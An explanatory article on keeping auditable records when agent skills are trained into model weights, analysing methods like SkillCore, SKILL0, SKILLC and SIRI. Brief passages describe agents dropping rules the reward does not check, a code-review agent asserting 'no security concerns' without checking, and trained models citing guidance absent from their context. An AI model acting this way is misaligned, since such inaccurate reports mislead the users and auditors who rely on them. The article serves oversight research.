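# Keeping auditable records of skills after they are trained into an agent's weights

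## Skill documents, training into weights, and what a record can tell an auditor

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a shell or a browser and reading what they return. Developers often give agents skills, which are written instructions, sometimes packaged with scripts, that the agent loads when it meets a certain class of task. In 2026 several research groups published methods for training what a skill teaches into the model itself, so that the agent follows the procedure without loading the document. Researchers call this internalization. The agent no longer has to reread the same text at every step, but it also no longer works from a text that a person can open and check. The developer may still have the old document, recordings of the agent's runs and notes on the training job. How far an auditor can rely on these records depends on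 what they want to know about the model.

### A code-review skill as text

Nous Research's *Github Code Review* is a typical skill document. It comes with an agent called Hermes, which loads the full text when a user asks for a code review. Following its instructions, the agent lists the changed files, reads the diff (the line-by-line record of what changed), searches it for strings like "password" and "api_key", works through a checklist, and sorts its findings under Critical, Warnings, Suggestions and Looks Good. The security part of the checklist begins with hardcoded secrets, which are passwords or keys written directly into the source code. Under a rule at the end, the agent requests changes if it finds a critical or warning-level issue that the author should fix before merging, and approves if it has only minor suggestions.

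Reading the file is enough to show an auditor things that a user might not expect. If the setup script finds no GitHub access token in the environment, it looks for one in the agent's settings file and then in Git's stored credentials. The sample command for approving a change includes a ready-made comment with the words "good test coverage, no security concerns". An agent that copies the sample word for word would post that assurance without having checked either.

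Comparing versions is nearly as easy, though the version number (1.1.0 here) is a weak guide. Agent Skills' *Specification*, an open format for such packages, requires only a name and a description. A version is optional metadata, and authors don't have to raise it after an edit. It is safer to compare the files themselves or their content hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files that change if the files change.

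An auditor can also run experiments on a skill written as text. The auditor can delete the checklist item on secrets, give the agent a proposed change containing a planted key, and see whether the review differs. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, adding, editing or removing a skill file takes effect within the current session. However, text that the agent has already loaded stays in the conversation, and Claude Code does not reread the file on later turns, so a clean comparison needs a fresh session. A project's own code-review skill replaces the one that ships with Claude Code, so deleting the project's file brings the bundled skill back unless somebody has disabled it.

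The experiment may well show no difference, because the search for "secret" and "api_key" is in another part of the document and a competent model probably looks for leaked keys without being told to. The auditor would then learn that the checklist item was not what made the agent careful. The agent also doesn't always follow the text it has loaded. Anthropic notes that when a skill seems to lose its influence, the content is usually still present and the model is choosing other approaches. In *Skill-to-LoRA*, Zhang and Qi (2026) call keeping skills in the prompt "convenient and auditable". Much of that auditability comes from being able to change the text and see how the agent's behavior changes.

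### Weights, and how training changes them

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Many current models have billions of them. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, the weights set how much importance the model gives to each part of its input. Nobody can find the item on hardcoded secrets in the weights and delete it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

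Supervised fine-tuning starts from an existing checkpoint and works through example texts, adjusting the weights so that the wanted tokens (words or pieces of words) become more probable. Some tokens in an example count and others do not. Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, a method for internalizing skills such as code review, compute the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as a weighted average:

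$$\text{loss} = \frac{w_1 \ell_1 + w_2 \ell_2 + \dots + w_N \ell_N}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_N}.$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the penalty for the token at position $t$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token given the tokens before it. The factor $w_t$ is 1 for tokens that the model should learn to produce and 0 for tokens that serve only as context. A text counts as a training target here when its tokens have $w_t = 1$. Text with $w_t = 0$ can still shape what the model learns, because the model uses it to predict later tokens, but the loss does not directly train the model to produce it.

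In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, often several times, without a reference answer to copy. Each recorded attempt is called a rollout. A scoring rule grades the attempts, and training then makes the actions in the better ones more probable and those in the worse ones less probable.

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and supplies a small correction to them. In LoRA, the common form, the correction to a weight matrix $W$ is the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with $W' = W + BA$. *Parametric Skills* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators can add, remove or swap adapters without modifying the base model. But they must attach each adapter to the exact checkpoint it was made for. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), loading an adapter onto a different version of the base model produces undefined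 behavior.

### Four routes from the document to the weights

The most direct way to train a skill document into a model's weights is to train on its text. *SPT* (2026), short for Skill Pre-Training, applies ordinary next-token prediction to 38,040 public skill packages from ClawHub, an online skill repository. This training comes after the model's general pre-training and before the fine-tuning that teaches it to follow instructions and call tools. The model learns to predict all of the skill text. Given the heading of a checklist, for example, it learns to produce the first item, then the second, and so on through the file.

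Most of the work is preparing the text. A package holds 5.74 files on average, which the method must combine into one sequence. It goes through the main instruction file line by line, inserts each supporting file directly after the line that first mentions it, and puts any remaining files at the end. The code-review skill, for example, refers to a separate template for review summaries, so the template's text would come right after that reference. The method then packs the sequences into blocks of 4,096 tokens, about 347.8 million tokens in all.

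Models that went through this stage averaged 9.11 to 24.96 points higher on four tool-use benchmarks than models that went straight to fine-tuning, across three model sizes and two kinds of later fine-tuning. The smallest model scored 22.06 when trained on the files in the order just described and 16.09 when trained on the same files in random order. Even an accurate list of the files would therefore omit their order, which affected the result.

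The training text also differed from the published packages. The cleaning step in *SPT* made 23,973 redactions of strings that looked like keys, tokens or passwords, and it dropped 25,632 lower-priority sections from 1,893 overlong packages. The redaction filter might well alter a code-review skill, which is full of shell commands about tokens and passwords. An auditor with only the public file may have a close approximation of the training target, but not the exact text.

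Another method gives an agent the skill document while it works, keeps recordings of the successful runs, and deletes the document from them before training. Each recording, called a trajectory, includes the task, reasoning, actions, tool results and outcome. Liu and colleagues use this method and compute the loss only on the agent's own messages and tool calls, so the document would not have been a training target even if it had stayed in the trajectory. Deleting it makes the model learn to act as though it had read the document, without having the text available.

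Reinforcement learning can also train a skill into the weights by withdrawing the skill document in stages. *SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts skill files into the model's context during early rollouts and lowers the number allowed until it reaches zero. The text is never a training target here either, because the rewards act on what the model itself did. The document affects which attempts the model makes, and therefore which ones can be rewarded.

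The last route compiles the document into an adapter, and whether the text is a training target depends on the method. *LatentSkill* (2026) and Zhao and colleagues both train a hypernetwork, a network that generates weights for another network. Early in training, the hypernetwork reads a skill and generates an adapter, and the base model with that adapter attached has to reproduce the skill's text, so the text is a target. Later training uses trajectories instead. Once trained, the hypernetwork turns a new code-review document into an adapter in a single forward pass, with no further training, so the new text is only an input. Zhang and Qi use no hypernetwork and train a separate adapter for each skill on demonstrations that a model wrote with the full document in its context. Their loss covers only the demonstrations, so the document is not a target.

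Training on behavior copies the conduct of an agent that had read the document, and that conduct may not match the document. Fragments of the text can still become training targets, since an agent may quote a checklist item while it works. But if the agent skipped the checklist's performance items in every recorded run, perhaps because the sample tasks were small, the archived file would list those items even though nothing in the training data had taught them. Conversely, if the agent opened every review by praising the author, the model would pick up a habit that isn't in the document.

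This also limits what an auditor can learn by asking the model to recite its instructions. A model trained on the words may reproduce the checklist but fail to apply it, and a model may apply the checklist reliably without being able to write it down if it was trained on trajectories.

### The records that remain

The skill document is the easiest thing to keep. Ideally, the record includes every version, with a content hash for each. The document shows what somebody wanted the agent to do.

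Archived trajectories are closer to the training itself because they show what the agent did in the runs the developer selected. If the developer removed the skill document from the trajectories before training, it matters which copy the archive holds. The original recording shows the agent using the document, while the edited copy is what the model trained on, so neither can fully replace the other.

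A provenance log records which version of the document was in context for which runs, which filters removed which runs, and which checkpoints the training job started from and produced. An entry for the code-review skill might show (these numbers are invented) that version 1.1.0 guided 400 runs, a quality filter kept 310 of them, and one job used those 310 to turn checkpoint A into checkpoint B.

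Real checkpoint histories branch more than that. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* lists several ways to make a checkpoint, each with its own dependencies. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, so it depends on that model as well as on the data. Merging combines the weights of several checkpoints, for instance by averaging them, so the result depends on all of them. A team that merges the code-review checkpoint into another product may carry the skill over without running any training, and a log that covers only training jobs would miss the transfer.

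### What went in, what the model does, and what caused it

An auditor can use these records to ask three different questions: what went into the model, what the model does now, and which source caused a given behavior. The questions are easy to confuse because the same skill document seems to answer all three.

Suppose a company trains version 1.1.0 of the code-review skill into its model on stripped trajectories and keeps flawless records of the training. Months later, it fine-tunes the model again on examples of short, friendly replies. A customer then submits a change with an API key written into the source code. The model approves the change and reports no security concerns.

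The records document what went into training about as well as an auditor could hope. The auditor can find the item on hardcoded secrets in version 1.1.0, count how many of the 310 trajectories involved a leaked key, and see what the agent did each time. The log also shows the second round of fine-tuning. These records are correct, but they would be equally correct if the model had not learned the change.

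According to the document, the model should have requested changes, but it approved the code. The log shows that more training took place after the skill was trained in, which gives the auditor a reason to suspect that training, but it doesn't record how the training affected code reviews. A growing gap of this kind between the retained records and the model's behavior is called documentation drift. To measure the gap, somebody has to test the current checkpoint with a fair number of planted keys, because a single approval could be a fluke. Later training may also not be the cause. The model may never have learned the item properly, in which case the document already described it poorly when the first training job finished.

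The cause is even harder to determine. The friendly replies in the second fine-tuning are one possible cause. Another is thin coverage, if only a handful of the 310 runs involved a leaked key. A third is the ready-made approval comment in the skill document, which the model's remark closely resembles. The resemblance doesn't show that the comment was the cause, because human reviewers often write similar sentences and the base model had probably read many of them before it encountered any skill. An auditor can identify these possible causes from the log but can't use it to choose among them.

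Saying that a particular source caused a behavior means that without it, the model would have behaved differently or shown that behavior less often. While the skill was text, an auditor could test such a claim in minutes by deleting a line. After training, deleting the file doesn't change the model. The equivalent test is to repeat the training without the suspected source and compare the results, preferably over several runs, since chance differences between training runs can also change behavior. Few auditors will have the budget or access to do this. Training-data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a behavior, and are meant to require less computation than retraining.

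The same problem is easier to overlook when the model behaves well. If the model had caught the key, the company could have pointed to the checklist item and credited its training, although the base model might have caught the key anyway.

With an adapter, an auditor can still test the effect of a skill as a whole. In *LatentSkill*, setting the adapter's scaling coefficient to zero restores the frozen base model, so the auditor can compare reviews with and without the skill. Testing only the item on secrets would require compiling an edited document into a new adapter, which may differ from the old one in other ways too.

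## Skill documents withdrawn during reinforcement learning

When reinforcement learning changes the model's own weights, nobody can switch the skill off afterwards for comparison, as they could with an adapter. SKILL0, which withdraws skill files in stages, instead tests the model with and without the files at regular intervals during training, and uses the difference to choose which files to remove. An auditor would want those measurements, but they record only task success, and a model can succeed at a task without doing what the file says.

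### How SKILL0 chooses which files to withdraw

Lu and colleagues tested SKILL0 on three kinds of task. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text. Search-QA is a group of seven question-answering datasets where the agent can call a search engine. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description.

The skill files contain short rules, with one file per category of task. The ALFWorld file on cleaning, for example, has rules for picking up the object, cleaning it at a sink, carrying it to its destination and putting it down, in that order. Before training, the developers set aside some tasks for validation and divide them into groups, one for each file, so the cleaning file has its own cleaning tasks.

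Training runs for up to 180 steps. Every ten steps, the model attempts the sub-tasks with skills in its context and again without them. The helpfulness of file $k$ is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\Delta_k = \text{Acc}_k^{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_k^{\text{without}}.$$

If the model completed 80% of the cleaning tasks with the skills and 65% without (invented numbers), the cleaning file's helpfulness would be 15 points. The method drops every file whose helpfulness is zero or less, ranks the others, and keeps the most helpful ones up to a budget. With $N$ files and $N_S$ stages of training, the budget in stage $s$ is

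$$M^{(s)} = \left\lceil N \cdot \frac{N_S - s}{N_S - 1} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. ALFWorld has 6 files and 3 stages, which gives

$$M^{(1)} = 6 \cdot \tfrac{2}{2} = 6, \qquad M^{(2)} = 6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 3, \qquad M^{(3)} = 6 \cdot \tfrac{0}{2} = 0.$$

Search-QA has 5 files, so its budgets are 5, 3 (2.5 rounded up) and 0. A stage can use fewer files than its budget if the filter has already dropped some. The last stage uses none, whatever the measurements were.

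It isn't entirely clear what the helpfulness number measures. In the text, Lu and colleagues describe one test with the file in question and one without it, but in their pseudocode, the first test includes every file that is still active. In that version, the cleaning file could get credit for advice in another file, so an auditor would need to know which version the developer ran.

Between these tests, the model trains on ordinary tasks with the remaining skill files in context. SKILL0 renders the skills and the agent's history as an image, which takes fewer tokens than text, and lets the model choose how strongly to compress the next image. The model is rewarded for completing the task, with a bonus for compression when it succeeds. Because the model reads images, the archived Markdown file doesn't show exactly what it saw. A complete record would also include the images or the compression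 settings.

### Scores after the files are gone

Lu and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images and text, and compared SKILL0 with three other reinforcement learning methods. GRPO is a standard method that uses no skills and keeps the history as text. AgentOCR also uses no skills but draws the history as an image. SkillRL keeps skills in the context even at test time. The numbers below are success rates in percent, and SKILL0 was tested without skill files.

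| Test | Model size | SKILL0 | AgentOCR | GRPO | SkillRL, with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 3B | 87.9 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| ALFWorld | 7B | 89.8 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 89.9 |
| Search-QA | 3B | 40.8 | 34.2 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| Search-QA | 7B | 44.4 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 47.1 |
| WebShop | 3B | 66.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| WebShop | 7B | 74.2 | 59.3 | – | – |

The gains in the paper's abstract (9.7, 6.6 and 10.1 points) are for the 3B model relative to AgentOCR. The same model scored 8.0 points higher than GRPO on ALFWorld and 4.4 points higher on Search-QA. The 3B SkillRL score comes from a simplified reproduction, so it may understate that method's performance.

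Nearly all of the average Search-QA gain comes from one of the seven datasets, Bamboogle, where the 3B model scored 63.7 and AgentOCR 24.0. The average gain on the other six was about one point.

In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, a different group (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) later ran SKILL0 on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. After 19.1 hours of training, the model's score on ALFWorld rose from 39.4% to 81.0%. The group's own method, which fine-tunes the model on recorded runs, reached 85.0% in 1.25 hours.

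### A model can lose its files before it has learned them

The last budget is zero by design, so a log entry that SKILL0 withdrew a file reflects the schedule. Several variants that Lu and colleagues ran on ALFWorld with the 3B model show how much this matters.

One variant used five stages, with budgets of 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0 files. Like the three-stage model, it finished training without any files, but it scored 71.1 on its own, 16.8 points lower. It still relied on the files for some chores. On tasks that involve cooling an object, it succeeded 83.9% of the time with the files back in context and 58.5% without them. An auditor who had only the overall averages, 70.3 with the files and 71.1 without, would conclude that the model no longer needed any of them.

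Another variant kept files at random instead of by helpfulness. The model scored 76.6 with files and 62.9 without, and its score on heating tasks fell from 86.7 to 25.0. When Lu and colleagues kept the budget at six files throughout, so that only the helpfulness filter could remove any, the model scored 85.9 with files and 72.6 without. The choice of files and the timing of their removal both affected the scores, so a developer who reported only that the curriculum had finished would omit important information about both.

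The most useful variant for an auditor never used skill files, and it scored 78.9. This is the retraining test from the previous section, applied to the whole collection of files. On this evidence, the files and their schedule account for about 9 of the 87.9 points, and reinforcement learning would have produced a fairly competent household agent without them. Nobody ran the same test on individual files or rules.

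According to Lu and colleagues, helpfulness starts low because the model hasn't yet learned to use the skill files, then rises, and finally falls again because (they argue) the model no longer needs them. A value near zero could therefore mean one thing at step 10 and the opposite at step 120. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, find the same ambiguity in rules that retire skills once they stop helping.

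### SKILLC compares runs within each update

In SKILL0, all attempts at a given training task have the same skill files in context. A successful attempt earns the same reward whether or not it depended on the files. *SKILLC* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) splits the attempts so that the model tries the task both with and without skills within a single update. As long as the attempts with skills do better, the method takes some credit away from them and gives extra credit to the attempts without skills. This correction shrinks as the gap closes.

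The gap also determines when a skill goes. Every ten steps, SKILLC measures success with and without skills for each type of task and updates a running average, in which the old value counts for 70% and the new measurement for 30%. Suppose the running average is 20 points and the new measurement is −10 (invented numbers again). The new average is

$$0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times (-10) = 11 \text{ points},$$

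so the skill stays, despite one bad measurement. SKILLC retires it once the average falls below zero, and a retired skill never comes back. The same average sets the share of attempts that receive skills. Writing the gap as a fraction, $\bar\Delta = 0.11$, the method computes

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\bar\Delta / 0.1}} \approx 0.75, \qquad \text{share} = 0.1 + 0.8 \cdot \max(2g - 1,\, 0) \approx 0.5,$$

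which means four of the eight attempts. With a very large gap the share approaches 0.9, and once the gap reaches zero it is 0.1. Lin and colleagues' appendix instead lists a fixed split of four and four, so the published description doesn't settle what a given run did. The run's own logs would.

The schedule is only partly data-driven, although Lin and colleagues call it "wholly data-driven". Their appendix also caps the number of active skills in ALFWorld at 6, then 3, then 0, as in SKILL0. A skill can disappear because the model stopped benefiting from it or because the cap came down. A log that gave the reason for each retirement would be much more useful than one that gave only the date. In WebShop, SKILLC has a single skill, which it supplies less often but never retires.

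With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SKILLC averaged 90.6 on ALFWorld without skills over five runs, compared with 85.9 for SKILL0, and 74.0 on WebShop, compared with 70.9. The abstract reports these differences as relative gains of 5.5% and 4.4%. Success on chores that involve two objects rose from 55.5 to 88.9, but success on the simplest pick-and-place chores fell from 100 to 88.5. Lin and colleagues warn that when a model already does well on a task, the measured gap is a weak signal and SKILLC may retire the skill too early.

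The results table also includes GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses no skill documents. GiGPO scored 90.8 on ALFWorld, and SKILLC scored 90.6 without skills. I would not read much into a difference of 0.2 points, but since GiGPO did about as well, SKILLC's score is not by itself evidence that the skills contributed to it.

SKILLC's advantage for record-keeping is that each comparison uses the same weights and the same task. *R²Orch* (2026) goes further by hiding skills at random and storing the resulting comparisons separately for each skill. Random hiding removes the bias that arises when the training procedure determines which attempts get help.

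### SIRI writes its own skills and then throws them away

*SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts without any skill documents, whereas SKILL0 and SKILLC start from supplied ones. The model first trains with GiGPO for 30 to 50 steps, ideally until it has completed 100 tasks. A frozen copy then writes skills based on the model's successful runs. Each skill has three parts: when to apply it, a strategy and a few key steps. The copy is instructed not to name particular objects, places or products. One published example, for WebShop, is to select the required options on a product page, check that constraints such as price still hold, and then buy.

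SIRI tests new candidate skills by giving retrieved skills to half of the attempts at a task. The difference in average reward between the two halves updates a running usefulness score for every skill retrieved for that task, so a useless skill can gain a good score if it is retrieved alongside useful ones. SIRI activates skills with positive scores and retires those whose scores stay negative.

In the last phase, the model learns to take the same actions without the skills in context as it took with them. The method copies actions only from tasks where the skills raised the average reward, and it gives more weight to actions to which the reinforcement learning assigned more credit. It does not copy the model's reasoning. The final line of the algorithm discards the skill bank.

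Midway through this process, a 7B model succeeded on WebShop 80.5% of the time with its skills and 71.9% without them. The finished model succeeded 81.3% of the time without them, compared with 72.8% for GiGPO alone. This is fairly good evidence that the benefit of the skills moved into the weights, since the model depended on the skills midway through training and no longer did by the end of the same run. However, He and colleagues list only one random seed, so another run could give a different result. On ALFWorld the gain over GiGPO was smaller, from 90.8% to 93.0%.

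A SIRI skill is the model's own summary of something it had already done, whereas a conventional skill file shows what a person wanted the agent to do. The summary might therefore describe the behavior better, but no person has approved it, and it may be wrong about why the run succeeded. An auditor would need the original run to check it, but SIRI doesn't store a pointer to that run among each skill's fields (condition, strategy, usefulness score, number of retrievals and status). A developer who follows the algorithm to its last line also discards the skill's text.

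A record of the skills would take little storage, as each skill is only a few lines long. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PATS*, also drop their temporary skills at deployment, but their system keeps better records. It summarizes groups of attempts in evidence cards, which contain success rates and sample sequences of observations and actions. A new skill needs at least two supporting cards, and the system logs edits to the skills, including proposals that fail its checks. A developer who archived the cards and the log could later show why a skill was added and when it changed.

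### What to keep from a reinforcement learning run

The rollouts are the largest record. In SKILL0's ALFWorld setup, each step uses 16 tasks with 8 attempts each, so 180 steps produce up to 23,040 rollouts. The archive would need to include failed attempts as well as successful ones, because training also lowers the probability of actions in failed attempts.

It matters, too, which attempts belonged together. SKILL0 converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage, which determines how strongly the attempt pushes the weights and in which direction:

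$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

If success counts as 1, failure counts as 0, and the compression bonus is ignored, a group of eight attempts with two successes has a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from the group. A rollout that follows a skill file perfectly may therefore be in the archive even though its reward never affected the weights. Even if the archive keeps the groups intact, it doesn't show which rollouts produced a later behavior, and estimating that requires gradient-based methods.

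The helpfulness measurements take up almost no space by comparison. SKILL0's pseudocode runs a test every ten steps except in the last stage, so six files produce at most 72 values over 12 rounds. Developers should also record the number of tasks behind each value. If they divided 1,000 validation tasks evenly among six files, each success rate would come from about 167 tasks. At success rates near 80%, the difference between two such rates would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so some files would be kept or withdrawn by chance.

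In the pseudocode, helpfulness tests stop once the budget is zero, which is when an auditor would most want them, although Lu and colleagues did plot success with and without skills to the end of training for their paper. A final test of the released checkpoint, reported separately for each file, would fill the gap. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) reports that success on old skills can drop to zero within a few steps of training on new ones, so the results would apply only to that checkpoint.

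### Success without following the file

One of the Search-QA files has a rule that the agent should confirm an answer in at least two independent, reputable sources. If the agent finds the right answer on the first page it reads and stops, SKILL0's reward for success is the same as if it had checked a second source. After enough training, the agent might well have dropped the second search, but its score would not show this and the archived file would still contain the rule.

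This is an inference from how the reward works. Lu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and He and colleagues report success rates, but not how often the finished models follow particular rules. *SkillScaffold* (2026) comes closer to testing what stayed in the weights. It takes fixed groups of training tasks on which skills had helped early on and retests them without skills at later checkpoints. Success rose by 29.6 points on ALFWorld and by 19.7 on WebShop, though the WebShop result was compatible with no change. This test still measures success rather than rule-following, and some of the rise may come from general improvement on tasks that had been hard for the model.

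How worrying this is depends on the rule. An ALFWorld agent can't complete a cleaning task with a dirty object, so a high success rate is decent evidence that it cleans things. Another file advises searching each cupboard only once, but the reward doesn't check how the agent searches. The rules that interest an auditor are often ones the reward doesn't check. A code-review agent rewarded for finding planted bugs could become very good at finding them without learning when to say that it had checked for security problems.

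## Training archives from which the skill has been removed

In supervised training on recorded runs, the model learns to copy what the agent did at each step, including steps that no reward checks. An auditor should therefore be able to learn more about the model's habits from the recordings than from a success rate. But developers usually remove the skill document and the agent's request for it from the recordings before training. If they keep only the edited copy, an auditor can read every training example and still not learn which skill the agent was following.

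### How SkillCore selects and edits its recordings

SkillCore, the method for internalizing skills such as code review, starts from recordings of real users' tasks. Liu, Ai and colleagues collected 3,352,057 recordings and found 108,514 (3.2%) in which the agent successfully loaded a skill and then took at least one more action. Labelling and editing all of these would have been expensive, so the group selected 44,960, trying to keep a wide range of skills.

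Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, then scored each recording's quality from 1 to 5. A recording needed at least a 4 and failed if the agent kept repeating an error or the user expressed dissatisfaction. Claude also scored each loaded skill for how widely its procedure could be reused. A debugging routine would score high, and instructions for one company's private interface would score low. SkillCore marked a skill call for removal if the skill scored at least 4, the agent applied the procedure, and the user's task was not about the skill itself.

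Removing a skill from the archive takes out the call that loaded it, the text that the call returned, any remarks in which the agent announced or managed its use of the skill, and every later access to the skill's own files. Software deletes this material exactly when it is separate from the rest of the agent's text. Claude rewrites passages that mix the two, so the archive can contain sentences that the original agent never wrote.

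An automatic check confirms that the marked calls and their results are gone, that all other skill calls are still there, and that every remaining tool call still has its result. Claude then reviews six properties of the edited recording, including whether the removal was complete and whether the conversation still makes sense. The 10,037 recordings that passed were 22% of those selected and 0.3% of the original collection. A length filter then dropped any that were too long to train on.

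### What the edited archive no longer shows

In a recording of a code review from which the skill has been removed, the user asks for a review, and the agent reads the diff, searches for leaked keys and reports its findings. A reader cannot tell from the text whether the agent was following version 1.1.0 of a skill or worked this way unprompted. The automatic check enforces this by rejecting any recording that still shows the marked call.

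Searching the archive for skill names would give misleading results, because it would find only the calls that the pipeline left in. By default, SkillCore mixes in one intact recording for every four edited ones, and the edited ones keep any skill calls that Claude didn't mark. For example, an edited recording might still show the agent loading a company's deployment skill but no longer name the code-review skill behind most of its steps.

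The link between a skill and a recording has to be stored elsewhere, such as in a provenance log. Saving it during editing would be easy, since SkillCore already gives messages and skill calls stable identifiers then. Liu, Ai and colleagues presumably kept some version of this link, because they later group their test tasks by how often each skill occurs in the final training set.

Recovering the link afterwards would be much harder. The recordings come from users' own environments, which nobody can readily rebuild, so an auditor can't rerun the tasks with and without a skill to see which recording it best explains. Because the data come from real users, an outside auditor may also need a privacy review to see even the edited copy.

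Some methods never put the guidance in the recording. In *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a second agent, the reviewer, checks each response before the student agent acts on it. The reviewer reads private guidance (tool specifications, warnings, skills and notes) and either passes the response or replaces it. Only the accepted response goes into the student's trajectory, and training ignores any reviewer remarks that remain there. The archive then shows one agent working competently, although the reviewer wrote some of its words. The hidden guidance had a large effect. In one comparison, students trained on guided reviews scored 30%, compared with 3% to 15% for students trained with other kinds of supervision, including reviews without the guidance. An auditor of such a model would need the private reviews as well as the trajectories.

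### The model stops loading skills that it still needs

SkillCore is meant to internalize only reusable procedures. Skills that contain private information or depend on an outside system have to stay in files that the model keeps loading. Liu, Ai and colleagues tested whether the model still loads them, using 228 tasks, each cut off just before the original agent loaded such a skill. They counted how often the model's next action was to call any skill.

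Another test used 348 tasks that stopped just before the agent loaded a reusable skill. The trained model had to continue for up to three rounds without the skill's text. Claude compared its continuation with the untrained model's and scored both from 1 to 5.

| Model | Training recordings | Skill calls where a skill is still needed | Skill calls where the skill should be internalized | Change in Claude's score |
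|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | none | 50.0% | 16.7% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | edited only | 13.2% | 2.6% | +1.23 (+54.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | edited and intact (SkillCore) | 52.6% | 19.5% | +1.00 (+42.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | none | 65.4% | 33.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | edited only | 7.0% | 0.9% | +0.45 (+16.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | edited and intact (SkillCore) | 65.8% | 30.2% | +0.22 (+7.3%) |

Training only on edited recordings cut calls to still-needed skills from 50.0% to 13.2% in the smaller model and from 65.4% to 7.0% in the larger one. The remaining calls were nearly always to the right skill (93.3% and 100%, respectively). The models had mostly stopped calling skills at all, as one would expect after thousands of examples in which the agent starts the task without calling one.

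This matters for documents that nobody tried to internalize. A company might keep its deployment procedure in a file so that people can read and change it. After this training, people could still read the file, but the model would open it far less often. Neither comparing versions of the file nor reading the archived code-review skill would reveal that drop.

Mixing in intact recordings restored the calls to about their original rate. It also restored calls to the skills that SkillCore was supposed to have internalized, at 19.5% and 30.2%, close to the untrained models' rates. If those skills' files are still installed, the finished model will sometimes load one and sometimes work from its weights alone. An auditor would have to test the model with and without the file loaded, since editing the file can only affect the runs that load it.

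The paper's abstract lists quality gains of 54.4% and 24.8% for SkillCore, but the SkillCore rows of the main results table show only 42.8% and 7.3%. The 54.4% is for the smaller model after training on edited recordings alone, the model whose skill calls had dropped to 13.2%. The 24.8% is for a version of the larger model that trained on twice as many edited recordings. The table is the better source because its SkillCore rows give the quality gain and the skill calls for the same model.

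In the table, the larger SkillCore model won 54.9% of its comparisons, but with 348 tasks the standard error is about 2.7 points, so its advantage could be chance. The smaller model's 75.9% is much harder to attribute to chance. Claude selected, edited and checked the training recordings before it judged the results, so it may have partly rewarded resemblance to recordings it had already approved. The test also supplies recorded tool results instead of running the tools, so it doesn't show whether the model would have finished the task.

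Restoring the missing link between skills and recordings would still not show an auditor how much each skill's recordings improved the model. Of the skills in the 348 tasks, 120 did not occur in the final training set. On tasks for those skills, the smaller model (trained on edited recordings only) won 82.2% of comparisons, almost the same as its overall 82.8%. The gains also did not rise steadily with the number of recordings per skill. Much of what the model learned was probably general, such as getting on with a task without stopping to look for instructions. Even if a log correctly showed that the code-review skill shaped 300 recordings, the model might have become just as good at code review without them.

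### Citing a document that is no longer there

SkillCore removes both the skill and the agent's remarks about it. A simpler method removes the skill document from the prompt but leaves the agent's words unchanged. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization*, Liu, He and colleagues studied how this affects the model. They had Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters attempt tasks with a skill in the prompt, then trained each model on its own successful attempts with the skill removed. The tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, purchases in WebShop, and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which the agent must infer from a few examples how one grid turns into another.

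In one puzzle, the agent tries to test its rule with a script called solve.py and finds that the file doesn't exist. It writes, "According to the task guidance, I need to create it." This is accurate while the skill is in the prompt. The skill is missing from the training copy, but the sentence is still a target, so the model learns to cite guidance that isn't in its prompt. Liu, He and colleagues call this context misalignment, meaning that an output refers to a source absent from the model's visible context. A plan to open a container, even a bad one, is misaligned in this sense only if the agent attributes it to a guide that isn't there.

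The table below gives the percentage of runs with at least one such reference, followed by success rates. "Teacher" means the successful runs used for training, judged as if the skill were absent. The other columns show the trained model working without the skill, first after ordinary training and then after a correction called masking.

| Task | Model | Teacher | Trained | Trained with masking | Success, trained | Success, with masking |
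|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 4B | 34.0 | 16.1 | 4.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| ALFWorld | 9B | 40.3 | 33.9 | 1.8 | 82.8 | 85.8 |
| WebShop | 4B | 64.8 | 46.0 | 3.4 | 39.2 | 41.6 |
| WebShop | 9B | 18.3 | 12.2 | 1.0 | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 4B | 44.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 9B | 75.4 | 37.3 | 10.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 |

References with missing sources appeared in 18.3% to 75.4% of the teacher runs, 12.2% to 46.0% of the trained models' runs, and at most 1.5% of the untrained models' runs. These numbers are for training that updates all the weights. With a LoRA adapter, the 4B model's rate on WebShop reached 79.8%.

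Another language model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, did the counting, but it did well when checked. People agreed with 255 of 260 passages it had flagged. A second model reread 1,245 runs that Kimi had cleared and found only five misses that people confirmed.

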